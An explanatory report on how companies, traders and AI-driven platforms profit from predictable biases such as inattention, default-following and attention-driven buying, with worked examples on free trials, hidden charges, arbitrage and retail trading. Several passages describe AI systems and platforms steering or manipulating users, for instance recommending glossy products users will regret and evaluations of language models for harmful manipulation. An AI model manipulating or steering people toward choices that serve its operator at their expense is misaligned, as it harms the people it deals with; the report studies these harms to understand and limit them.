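# How AI systems and traders exploit predictable human biases, and what could limit it

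## What does it mean to exploit a predictable bias?

In this report, exploiting a bias means profiting from a person's predictable error at that person's expense. A cognitive bias is a predictable way in which people's judgements or choices depart from what would serve their own aims. Because a bias pushes many people in the same direction, rather than producing random errors that tend to cancel out, an outsider who knows about it can guess what they will do and sometimes make money from the guess. Professional traders have long done this at the expense of private investors. Online sellers can do it too, now with AI systems that learn customers' habits from records of their past behaviour.

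Psychologists usually trace biases to heuristics, the shortcuts people use to decide quickly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) likewise define biases as "systematic and predictable errors" that come from relying on heuristics. Because these shortcuts often serve people well, judging whether a choice is an error takes care.

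### Three biases

Individual investors tend to buy stocks that catch their attention. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, found that these investors buy more than they sell of stocks that are in the news, that trade at unusually high volume or that have just had an extreme one-day gain or loss. They argue that someone looking for a stock to buy cannot examine thousands of candidates, so they consider the ones that stand out. Selling involves no such search, because most private investors sell only what they already own. A burst of attention therefore brings in more individual buyers than sellers, and it can do so even when the news is bad.

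People also stick with defaults, the options that take effect if they do nothing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American employer's pension plan before and after it began enrolling new staff automatically. Participation rose, and many of the new staff kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. A later meta-analysis pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School's summary, defaults shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect, though several studies found no effect and two found the reverse. Madrian and Shea attribute the behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice, and taking advice is not obviously a mistake. Bias is clear when a person would choose differently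 after a minute's thought and could easily switch, but still does not.

The third bias is overvaluing small chances of large gains. A ticket with a 5% chance of paying $100 is worth $5 on average. Someone who would turn down $8 in cash to keep it is treating the 5% chance as if it were larger. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues tested people with real money and found that they valued a lottery above its average payout when the chance of winning was 5%, and below it when the chance was 50%, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Some investors ‘bet the farm’*. This bias seems to cost investors money. In *Prospect Theory and Stock Returns*, Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang scored stocks by how attractive their past returns would look to someone who overweights small chances and feels losses more keenly than gains. High-scoring stocks later earned less in the United States and in most of 46 other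 markets. The score combines both tendencies, so the result does not isolate the effect of overweighting small chances.

### What prediction is worth

A behaviour model is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts what a person will do next from what they have done before. For example, a company that wants to predict who will forget to cancel a free trial can train a model on its records of past customers, including whether each one cancelled in time. The model then estimates the probability that a new customer will forget. It learns which recorded details went with forgetting in the past, so nobody has to supply a theory of why people forget.

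In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that such models predict fast, emotional reactions more easily than considered wishes, because those reactions are frequent and similar across people. If this is right, a system trained only to predict clicks will tend to learn people's biases first. Lerman offers this as a framework for research, and it still needs direct measurement.

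A hypothetical example shows how prediction can make a bias profitable to exploit. A company has a million users and can offer them a trial at a cost of $3 per offer. If it offers the trial to everyone, 5% will forget to cancel and bring in $40 each, so the company will lose $1 million. If it instead uses an accurate behaviour model to pick out 100,000 users, 30% of whom will forget, and offers the trial only to them, it will make a profit of $900,000.

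| Who gets the offer | Offers | People who forget | Income | Cost | Result per offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $1 loss |
| Users with a 30% predicted rate | 100,000 | 30,000 | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | $9 profit |
| The remaining users | 900,000 | 20,000 | $0.8 million | $2.7 million | $2.11 loss |

An offer breaks even when the chance of forgetting to cancel is $3 divided by $40, or 7.5%. The average user is less likely than that to forget, so a company without the model would make no offer and nobody would be charged. With the model, the company makes the offer to 100,000 people, and 30,000 of them forget and each pay $40 for something they did not want. The other 70,000 cancel in time and get a free trial, so the offers are profitable even if the model is wrong about most of the people it selects.

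Data from real subscriptions suggest that the sums at stake are large. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied subscribers whose payment cards had expired or gone missing. These subscribers usually have to enter a new card's details, which turns an automatic renewal into an active choice. At all ten services in the study, cancellations jumped in the month this happened. From the size of the jump, they estimated that the probability of a subscriber making an active decision in an ordinary month is only 0.18, averaged over the services. They estimated that this inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200%. An alternative model, in which subscribers pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, gives an estimate of 120%. The data cannot separate the two explanations. Both estimates also take the initial subscribers as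 given, so the gain to sellers is smaller if some people foresee their own inertia and never sign up.

An earlier version of the work, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023), found that inattention was higher among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which the economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. Ordinary financial records therefore carry information about who will forget, but that does not mean any of the ten services used such records.

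In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, the economists Heidhues and Kőszegi use the title phrase for what the imaginary company does, which is to base its offers on information about who is likely to make mistakes. In their theory, this often lowers total welfare in settings where ordinary price discrimination, based on customers' preferences, does not. A firm that knows a customer is naive becomes more willing to accept waste, such as a distorted product or contract, to profit from the customer's mistake.

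Prediction is not harmful in itself. The company could use the same 30% score to decide who should get a reminder before the trial ends. Bar-Gill and Sunstein argue in *Algorithmic Harm* that algorithms are likely to help well-informed, unbiased consumers but can seriously harm those who are poorly informed or biased.

### Anticipating an error and steering someone into it

The company in the example finds forgetful people and makes them an offer, without changing anyone's tendency to forget. A trader can be even less involved, and financial markets provide the clearest cases of people profiting from an error they did nothing to cause.

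A retail investor is an individual who trades with their own money, usually through a broker's app. The other side of the trade is often a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell. Suppose it will buy a share at $20.00 and sell one at $20.02. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and the firm earns it whenever one customer sells and another buys before the price moves. The firm's main risk is trading with someone who knows more than it does. A person who buys because of a headline seldom poses that risk, which helps explain why some trading firms pay brokers to send them retail orders.

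A trader who thinks that excited buyers have pushed a price too high can sell short by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. The trader gains if the price has fallen and loses if it has risen. The potential loss has no upper limit because the price can keep rising. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a set date. Many options cost little, usually expire worthless and occasionally pay many times their price, so they appeal to people who overvalue small chances. A trader who sells such an option at an inflated price profits from this bias, but risks a large loss if the option pays off.

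All of these traders can work in silence. A platform that decides what people see has another way to profit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the difference formally. Let φ stand for the predictive model a platform uses now and θ for one it might use next. Write D(φ) for the behaviour people show under the present model, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average error of the new model on that behaviour. Once the platform deploys the new model, people may behave differently, and the error that counts becomes Risk(θ, D(θ)). That quantity splits into two parts:

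Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part measures how well the new model fits people as they are. Reducing it is ordinary learning, or anticipation. The part in brackets measures how much the error changes because the model has changed people. A platform can push that part below zero by moving people towards behaviour the model predicts more accurately, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show how much steering any platform does. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that the distinction also applies to goals besides accuracy, and profit is the one that matters here. In this wider sense, steering means changing what people see or receive so that they choose what the system's operator wants.

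In the free trial example, suppose the company stops sending reminders and the share of users who forget rises from 5% to 10%. The company can now offer the trial to all million users, without predicting who will forget, and earn $1 per user instead of losing $1. It can also predict which users most need reminders and withhold them only from those users.

Steering does not require a false statement either. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a platform that offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and a platform with good data can learn which ones. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge leaves the user better off. If it lasts, the platform gains by steering the user towards glossy products, the user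 loses, and a larger catalogue gives the platform more low-quality, glossy products to show.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Acemoglu and colleagues call that manipulation. Others define manipulation by what an influence does to a person's reasoning, so they would want to know more about how the platform presents its products. From here on, this report uses the definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which builds on work by El-Sayed and colleagues.

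Rational persuasion means giving a person relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, being open about the goal, and leaving the person free to think it over. It works only if the evidence holds up to that scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation intended to cause a false belief. A countdown clock on the free trial is deceptive when there is no real deadline. A message meant to make the customer feel guilty about leaving can be manipulative even if it contains no false statements.

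Coercion restricts people's choices, for instance by a threat that nobody could be expected to resist. Nudging changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all open, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, meant arrangements that help people choose better. A company that preselects its most expensive plan uses the same mechanism for its own benefit.

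Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed on where one ends and the other begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who knows that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudges argue that choosing the first wording need not be manipulative, because the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The comparison shows that a surgeon can't justify a wording just by saying that some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle which wordings are manipulative.

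There is also a dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define it as influence without the person's full awareness. Yet nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative. A definition based on reasoning handles those cases better, but it has trouble with others, such as a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs, which may work on feeling alone and which few would object to. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that even where the theory is clear, the distinction is hard to apply in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Researchers can still look for particular manipulative cues, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt, without having to classify the whole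 conversation.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues use a definition under which manipulation always does some harm in the process, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. It also does harm in the outcome only if it changes what the person believes or does and that change is bad for them. Honest argument can lead to bad outcomes too. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that gives good reasons to eat more healthily and persuades someone who then develops an eating disorder.

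Harm in the process and harm in the outcome need separate measurements. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, how often a system uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process. For the outcome, they measure efficacy, how much people's beliefs or actions change after interacting with the system. In their experiments, propensity did not reliably predict efficacy. Efficacy is a rough proxy for harm because it also includes changes of mind caused by honest arguments in the same conversation.

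Exploiting a bias doesn't always involve manipulation, and manipulation doesn't always lead to a worse outcome for its target. A trader who sells an overpriced share to someone excited by a headline may leave the buyer poorer without having influenced the buyer's reasoning. A guilt trip that fails does harm in the process, though its target loses nothing. The fitness coach may manipulate a client who ends up healthier and glad of it. A ban on manipulation would probably not affect the company with the free trial, which could state its terms plainly, make cancelling easy and still collect $40 from each of the 30,000 people its model predicted would forget.

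## Why does competition not remove the profit from other people's errors?

The company with the free trial makes $900,000 from customers who forget to cancel. An economist might ask why no rival takes those customers away by offering the same service with a reminder. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama made a similar argument about financial markets, according to *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990). They held that when mistaken investors push a price away from what an asset is worth, better-informed traders, called arbitrageurs, bet against them and push it back. If enough arbitrageurs compete, the gap becomes too small to earn them much. Meanwhile, the mistaken investors lose money to the arbitrageurs and eventually disappear from the market.

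### Betting against a crowd

De Long and colleagues built a model in which neither of these things has to happen. It has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. One always sells for $1. The other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what people will pay for it. Some people, the noise traders, act on worthless information and misjudge next period's price by a random amount. The rational traders know that the two assets pay the same, and they would like to buy the second whenever it falls below $1. But everyone in the model has to sell after one period, and by then the noise traders may have become even gloomier. The rational traders therefore make only limited bets, and the price stays wrong:

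p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the share of noise traders, ρ is their current misjudgement, ρ\* and σ² are its average and variance, r is the dividend, and γ measures how much traders dislike risk. The first term is what the asset is worth. The second moves the price with the noise traders' mood, and the third raises it if they are optimistic on average. The last term lowers the price because buyers want compensation for the chance that the mood will change. The dividend is certain, so the noise traders are the only source of risk.

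That discount can keep noise traders in the market. If they are moderately optimistic, they hold more of the discounted asset than rational traders do and can earn higher average returns. They also face larger swings in wealth, and De Long and colleagues concede that most of them might end up poor while a few become very rich. If newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, noise trading can spread, but if they also consider the risk, it dies out. An earlier analysis by Figlewski found that even noise traders who lose on average might take a very long time to lose most of their money, because cautious opponents place small bets.

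The model's result depends on short horizons and shared errors. As traders become able to wait longer, the price approaches $1. If people's errors about different assets are unrelated, arbitrageurs can spread their bets over many assets and largely cancel out the risk, so a burst of attention to a single stock would not be enough to produce this result.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that professionals might have short horizons because they mostly invest other people's money. In their numerical example, a company's shares are worth $100 million, but pessimistic investors will spend only $70 million on them. Arbitrage funds invest all the $20 million they have, which brings the market value to $90 million. (They hold some cash back if they think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%.) If the pessimists then cut their spending to $60 million, the funds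 lose money, and their clients withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. The market value falls to $76.4 million. Anyone who buys at that point will earn 31%, because in this model the price is sure to recover one period later. But the funds are selling, because they have only $16.4 million left to invest, less than their existing stake is worth.

Most of this fall comes from the deeper pessimism itself, and the withdrawals explain little of it. The value would have been $77.1 million if clients had left the remaining money in the funds, and $80 million if the funds could have topped themselves back up to $20 million. Withdrawals do more damage when clients react more strongly to losses.

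Shleifer and Vishny consider the objection that a fund could wait out a moderate loss if its clients were slow to leave. They reply that few funds restricted withdrawals for long, because clients feared being stuck with a bad manager, and that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as their collateral falls too far. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* presents a more serious challenge. It describes traders with little capital who investigated overvalued companies, revealed their findings and made money as the prices fell. A trader who sells short and then publishes convincing evidence doesn't have to outlast other investors, because the trader profits when they change their minds. This should work better when there is a specific fact to reveal than against general enthusiasm.

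### Buying ahead of the crowd

In the models so far, rational traders push against the error. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes how they may first add to it when other investors buy because the price has been rising. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) cite survey evidence that American home buyers' expectations of future price rises closely follow past rises. The surveys support the assumption that rising prices lead people to buy, though they measure expectations rather than purchases.

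Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a form easy to illustrate. Suppose a share costs $100. On Monday, some speculators learn good news that raises its expected payout to $110. Everyone else hears the news on Tuesday, when trend followers also buy in proportion to Monday's price rise. The share pays out on Wednesday, and the exact amount is uncertain until then.

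Without the speculators, the price doesn't move on Monday, so the trend followers have no rise to follow. On Tuesday the price goes to $110, which is correct. With the speculators, the price has to be the same on Monday and Tuesday, because they would trade away any difference they could foresee. Call this price p. Suppose that each dollar of Monday's rise makes the trend followers want half as many shares as other investors will sell for each dollar by which the price exceeds $110. Tuesday's purchases and sales then balance when

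½(p − 100) = p − 110

which gives a price of $120. The speculators can work this out on Monday. Each is willing to pay anything up to $120 for a share that will sell for $120 the next day, so together they bid the price up to $120 at once, and that jump is what brings in the trend followers. On Tuesday the speculators sell to them and then go further, selling short at $10 more than the share will pay on average. They don't push the price all the way back to $110 because the payout might turn out to be high, and the $10 compensates them for that risk.

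The speculators compete to buy ahead of demand they expect, and in this case their competition creates the mispricing. None of them intends to inflate the price, and each is too small to do it alone.

The result depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner add another trading day before the payout and let the trend followers respond only to the latest price change. With the same numbers, the price now goes straight to $110 and stays there with speculators, but overshoots to $115 without them. Speculators inflate the price only if trend followers are still reacting to the original jump on the last day of trading, when betting against them is risky. De Long and colleagues therefore show that rational traders can make a mispricing worse, but not that they usually do.

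### Charges that buyers overlook

A short seller who publishes evidence makes money when other people learn the truth, but in many product markets nobody makes money when buyers learn it. Gabaix and Laibson explain this with the example of a hotel in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

Suppose a hotel spends $100 to supply a room and charges $30 for extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost it nothing. Half the guests don't think about the extras when they book, and later pay for them. The other half expect the charge and avoid it, at a cost of $10 in inconvenience. Extras therefore bring in an average of $15 per guest, and competition pushes the price of the room down to $85, where the hotel just breaks even. A rival now offers rooms at $100 with everything included, and runs advertisements explaining how the first hotel makes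 its money.

| Guest | Room | Extras | Inconvenience | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware, at the $85 hotel | $85 | $30 | $0 | $115 |
| Aware, at the $85 hotel | $85 | $0 | $10 | $95 |
| Any guest at the all-inclusive rival | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

Guests who miss the advertisement compare $85 with $100 and choose the first hotel. Guests who see it learn how to stay at the first hotel for a total of $95, so they choose it too, and the rival gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching customers about the trick makes them less profitable to the firm that exploits them but doesn't win them for the firm that taught them. The free trial could work the same way, because a forgetful customer who hears a rival's warning can set a reminder and still take the trial.

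Competition has removed the hotel's profit in this example, but the unaware guests still pay $15 more than their stay costs to provide. That money funds a $15 discount for the aware guests, although avoiding the extras takes them effort equivalent to $10. A regulator who looked only at the hotel's profits would miss the problem.

The rival fails only if guests can avoid the charge cheaply. If avoiding it cost more than $15, an informed guest would pay over $100 in total at the first hotel and would do better to switch. In general, Gabaix and Laibson find that hidden charges can survive when the share of unaware buyers is larger than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge itself, a ratio of one third in this example. An AI assistant that made avoidance almost free would protect its user but also give them even less reason to move to the honest rival.

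The model also depends on some buyers not thinking about the charge at all. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and a British survey in which about half of respondents had no idea what their bank charged for common services. These figures show that people don't know the prices, which is weaker than what the model requires. A buyer who doesn't know a hidden price can still suspect that it is high, and if all buyers did, firms would do better to advertise their charges.

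### How fast people learn

People who have paid a hidden charge once may avoid it the next time, and Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Suppose customers choose a bank once and then face a $30 fee ten times, which they can avoid for $10 each time. Half of them are unaware of the fee at first. If these customers learn after paying it once, competition gives everyone a discount of only $15 on the account. An informed customer would spend $100 avoiding all ten fees, so an honest bank that charged no such fees would easily win that customer. The discount exceeds $100 only if the unaware customers pay the fee at least seven times out of ten. Fairly quick learning is therefore enough to break the curse.

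Bank customers do learn, and Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Gabaix and Laibson, found that they pay less in such fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and firms invent new charges. People also have to notice that they are paying before they can learn. At the rate Einav and colleagues estimated, subscribers take an average of about five and a half months to make an active decision. Neither of De Long and colleagues' models of investors includes a measured speed of learning, and only trading records can show how much investors keep losing.

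### A platform that knows which products will disappoint

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of glossy products, the speed of learning also determines whether data helps or harms the user. The platform offers one product at a time and sets its price. A bad product eventually disappoints the user, but not while it is glossy, and a good product never does. The user knows that some products are glossy but can't tell which, and without data on similar users the platform can't tell either.

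Suppose a month's use of a good product is worth $100 and a bad product is worth nothing. The user thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, so the platform can charge $50 for the first month. Half of all bad products are glossy for the whole month, and the rest have a 50% chance of disappointing the user during it, so a bad product has a 75% chance of getting through the month without trouble. If the user sees no trouble, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the product is good to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75), or 57%, and the platform can raise the price to $57. A platform with data may have known from the start that the product was glossy and therefore worthless.

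This knowledge affects the platform's choice in two ways. A glossy product can't disappoint for a while, so the user's confidence and the price both rise, which is a reason to offer it. But once the gloss wears off and the user discovers the fault, the product earns nothing, which is a reason to offer something that may really be good. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the first effect is stronger if gloss wears off slowly enough, and the second if it wears off faster than a certain rate. The data therefore harms users in the first case and helps them in the second, while the platform's profit rises in both. The theorems don't cover rates in between. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a summary of this work, treats gloss that fades quickly as equivalent to users who quickly discover and correct their mistake.

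The key assumption is that users infer nothing from what the platform chooses to show them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that suspicious users could treat any offer other than the product they already rate highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then make no use of its extra knowledge. That would protect users from long-lasting gloss, but it would also deny them the better recommendations they get when gloss fades quickly.

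The model has only one platform, so it can't show whether a competitor would stop the manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that new platforms might help if they could credibly commit to using data differently. Such a platform might have better prospects than the honest hotel, because the manipulating platform in this model charges users everything they expect a product to be worth, which leaves informed users no discount to stay for. Attracting users who don't realise what their current platform knows would be harder, because they have no reason to look for a platform that promises not to exploit that knowledge.

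## How do sophisticated traders profit from retail investors' habits?

Some brokers and exchanges have given economists enough records to work out how much retail investors lose through their habits and who profits.

### What the habits cost

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The stock market returned 17.9% a year over that period. The average household earned 16.4%, and the fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%. Before costs, the most active traders did about as well as everyone else. They fell behind because they traded far more often, and buying and then selling a stock cost about 3% of its value in commissions and another 1% in the bid-ask spread.

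Barber and Odean attribute the heavy trading to overconfidence, since people who overrate their information act on it too often. They tested this in *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001) by comparing men with women, because psychologists had found men to be more overconfident about money. Men traded 45% more than women, and trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. The result fits the explanation, though men might also enjoy trading more.

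Most of the money these households lost went to their brokers. The records don't show that sophisticated traders profited from the households' habit. Many American brokers have since stopped charging commissions on share trades.

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) analyzed every trade on the Taiwanese stock market from 1995 to 1999, along with the type of investor behind it. Trading lowered individuals' combined returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Taxes on trades accounted for 34% of that loss and commissions for 32%. Another 27% arose because the shares that individuals bought did worse than the ones they sold, and the last 7% came from moving in and out of the market at bad times. So only about a third of the loss could have gone to other traders.

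Institutions, such as funds and securities firms, gained 1.5 percentage points a year. According to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, foreign institutions made half of these profits. The figures don't measure how much of the individuals' loss came from bias. Some individuals probably sold because they needed the cash, and others probably made a sensible guess but traded against someone who knew more.

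### Filling impatient orders

A trader who places an aggressive order accepts the best available price and trades at once, while one who places a passive order sets a price and waits for someone to accept it. Barber and colleagues found that virtually all of the Taiwanese individuals' trading losses came from their aggressive orders, while institutions made money on both kinds. Over short periods, most of the institutions' profit came from passive orders filled by impatient traders.

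A firm can earn this money without knowing why a customer wants to trade. Suppose the market maker buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02 when the share is really worth $20.01. It earns one cent per share from an uninformed buyer and loses four cents per share to a buyer who knows the share is about to rise by five cents. It breaks even if one buyer in five is informed. If it can find orders where only one buyer in twenty is informed, it earns an average of three quarters of a cent per share at the same prices.

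Wholesalers, the American firms that pay brokers for retail orders, want such a stream. The uninformed buyer in the example loses only a cent, a reasonable price for trading immediately, but these losses add up for someone who trades every day on worthless information.

### Betting against a rush of buyers

Traders can make more per share when many people buy the same stock at once. Robinhood, an American trading app, used to publish the number of its users who held each stock, and the website Robintrack saved the figures. *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used these figures for May 2018 to August 2020. On an average day, 35% of Robinhood users' net buying went into ten stocks, compared with 24% for retail investors in general. The stocks users bought most heavily each day fell by an average of 4.7% over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting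 for the market's movement.

Outages at Robinhood made it possible to test whether its users pay more attention to eye-catching stocks than other retail investors do, which can't be determined from the popularity figures alone. During the outages, customers of other brokers could still trade, and retail trading fell most in the stocks that were attracting the most attention. Barber and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the relatively inexperienced investors the app had drawn in and partly to its design.

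According to UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?*, short sellers noticed these rushes and bet against the stocks, which fell 9% after the most extreme ones. Their profit would have been smaller than these falls suggest, because short sellers have to pay to borrow shares, and popular targets can be expensive to borrow. At a fee of 50% a year, borrowing shares for a month costs about 4.2% of their value, which would use up most of an average fall of 4.7%.

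Profiting from retail investors' enthusiasm also depends on timing. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2011) measured retail interest by how often people searched for a stock on Google. A jump in searches predicted higher prices for about two weeks, followed by a reversal within the year. Someone who sold short as soon as searches rose would probably have lost money at first, so a trader who expects the enthusiasm to last a little longer can do better by buying.

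### Riding a bubble

Some hedge funds did this during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) collected the quarterly reports in which 53 hedge fund managers had to list their American shareholdings. The funds had put a larger share of their money into technology stocks than those stocks made up of the whole market, rather than resisting the rise in prices. They then tended to cut their holdings of individual stocks before those stocks collapsed, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the fall.

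The reports omit short positions, so a fund that seemed to be betting on technology could have been betting against it. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by examining the funds' returns, which also rose and fell with technology stocks. Their evidence fits the theory of De Long and colleagues, in which informed traders buy ahead of trend followers. But holding a rising stock doesn't prove that a manager planned to sell it to someone more foolish. Some managers may have believed in the boom and later changed their minds.

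Brunnermeier and Nagel also contrast Tiger Management with the Quantum Fund, run by George Soros's firm. Tiger refused to buy technology stocks, lost clients as a result and announced in March 2000, the month the market peaked, that it was closing. Quantum bought technology stocks in 1999, did very well for a while and still held many when prices fell.

Shareholding reports don't show who bought what the funds sold. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) came closer with trading records that separated individuals from institutions. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. While prices were rising, though, institutions had bought more of the new technology shares than individuals had. Professionals therefore helped to inflate the bubble, many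 of them with other people's savings.

### When the crowd keeps buying

In early 2021, short sellers were betting heavily that the share price of GameStop, a struggling American chain of video game shops, would fall. They had sold more shares than were available for public trading, which can happen when someone buys a borrowed share and lends it out again. Then users of the internet forum Reddit began encouraging each other to buy, and the closing price rose from about $20 on 12 January to $347.51 on 27 January. A fund that had sold short at $20 and had not yet bought the shares back had lost more than 16 times what it received for them.

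Melvin Capital, a hedge fund with a large bet against the company, lost 53% in January, according to the Wall Street Journal. It received $2.75 billion from other investors and closed its position before the peak. The share price had fallen back to about $40 by 19 February. Melvin's managers could have been right about the company's value and still lost money, which is the risk that Shleifer and Vishny describe.

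Short sellers had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2021) found in *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* that these purchases were only a small part of all buying. The price also stayed high after most of them had stopped, so the staff concluded that retail enthusiasm had sustained it. They found no sign that hedge funds as a group had suffered badly. One fund, Senvest, had bought early and made about $700 million, according to the Wall Street Journal. The traders who lost money in January had correctly seen that retail investors might overpay, but had underestimated by how much.

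### When retail investors are right

If retail buying were always a mistake, a professional could simply sell whatever private investors bought. Several studies suggest that this would lose money.

Kelley and Tetlock (2013), in *How Wise Are Crowds?*, examined American retail orders from 2003 to 2007. Stocks that retail investors bought on balance did better over the following month than those they sold, and the gains didn't reverse. This was true of both passive and aggressive orders, but apparently for different reasons. Passive buyers bought after a price had fallen and benefited when it recovered. Aggressive buying predicted company news, including earnings surprises, which suggests that some of these investors had information that prices didn't yet reflect.

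Boehmer, Jones and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with public data in *Tracking Retail Investor Activity*. American wholesalers often fill retail orders at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price. The economists used these fractions to identify retail trades and tell purchases from sales. Stocks with net retail buying beat those with net selling by about 0.1 percentage points over the next week. Part of this gap arose because retail investors kept buying the same stocks, which would push up the price whether or not they were right.

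Their method misclassifies many trades. For *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts* (2024), Barber, Huang and colleagues placed about 85,000 trades of their own and checked how the method classified them. It identified only 35% as retail trades, and it mislabelled purchases as sales, or sales as purchases, in 28% of those. Kelley and Tetlock had the actual orders, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

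Barber, Lin and Odean (2024) offer an explanation in *Resolving a Paradox* for how retail buying can predict gains while retail investors lose. Studies of prediction usually count every stock equally, but investors don't spread their money equally. Suppose they buy ten stocks:

| Stocks | Net retail buying in each | Later return | Total gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine ordinary stocks | $1 million | +0.5% | $45,000 gain |
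| One stock in the news | $50 million | −3% | $1,500,000 loss |

These investors lost $1,455,000 on $59 million, or about 2.5%, because they put most of the money into the one stock that fell. Their buying looks well informed if judged by the average stock they bought, which rose by 0.15%.

Barber, Lin and Odean found this pattern in real trades. They tested a strategy of buying the stocks with the strongest net retail buying and shorting those with the strongest net selling. It lost 15.3% a year among stocks in which retail investors traded heavily and gained 6.4% a year among the rest. Smaller retail trades were more concentrated in attention-grabbing stocks and did worse. A professional betting against retail investors therefore needs to know where they are crowding together, because betting against them everywhere means losing money to the better-informed ones.

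### What AI adds

Language models can read news faster than people and more flexibly than older programs that counted positive and negative words. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked ChatGPT whether each headline was good, bad or unclear news for a company's share price. They scored the answers 1, −1 and 0, then simulated buying companies with good scores and shorting those with bad ones. They used only headlines published after the model's training data ended, so that it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

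The scores predicted the next day's returns, particularly for small companies and after bad news. In a later version of the work, GPT-4 correctly judged the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, because the price moved before a trader could act. The simulated profit came from the slower movement that followed. It shrank over the period studied as more people began using language models, which is the expected effect of competition. Actual profits would also have been lower than in the simulation because small companies' shares are expensive to trade.

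In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues ran several published strategies on more than 100 stocks over about two decades. Most of the advantage reported in earlier tests, which used a few stocks over short periods, disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this is better evidence of the weakness of short tests than of what AI can do now.

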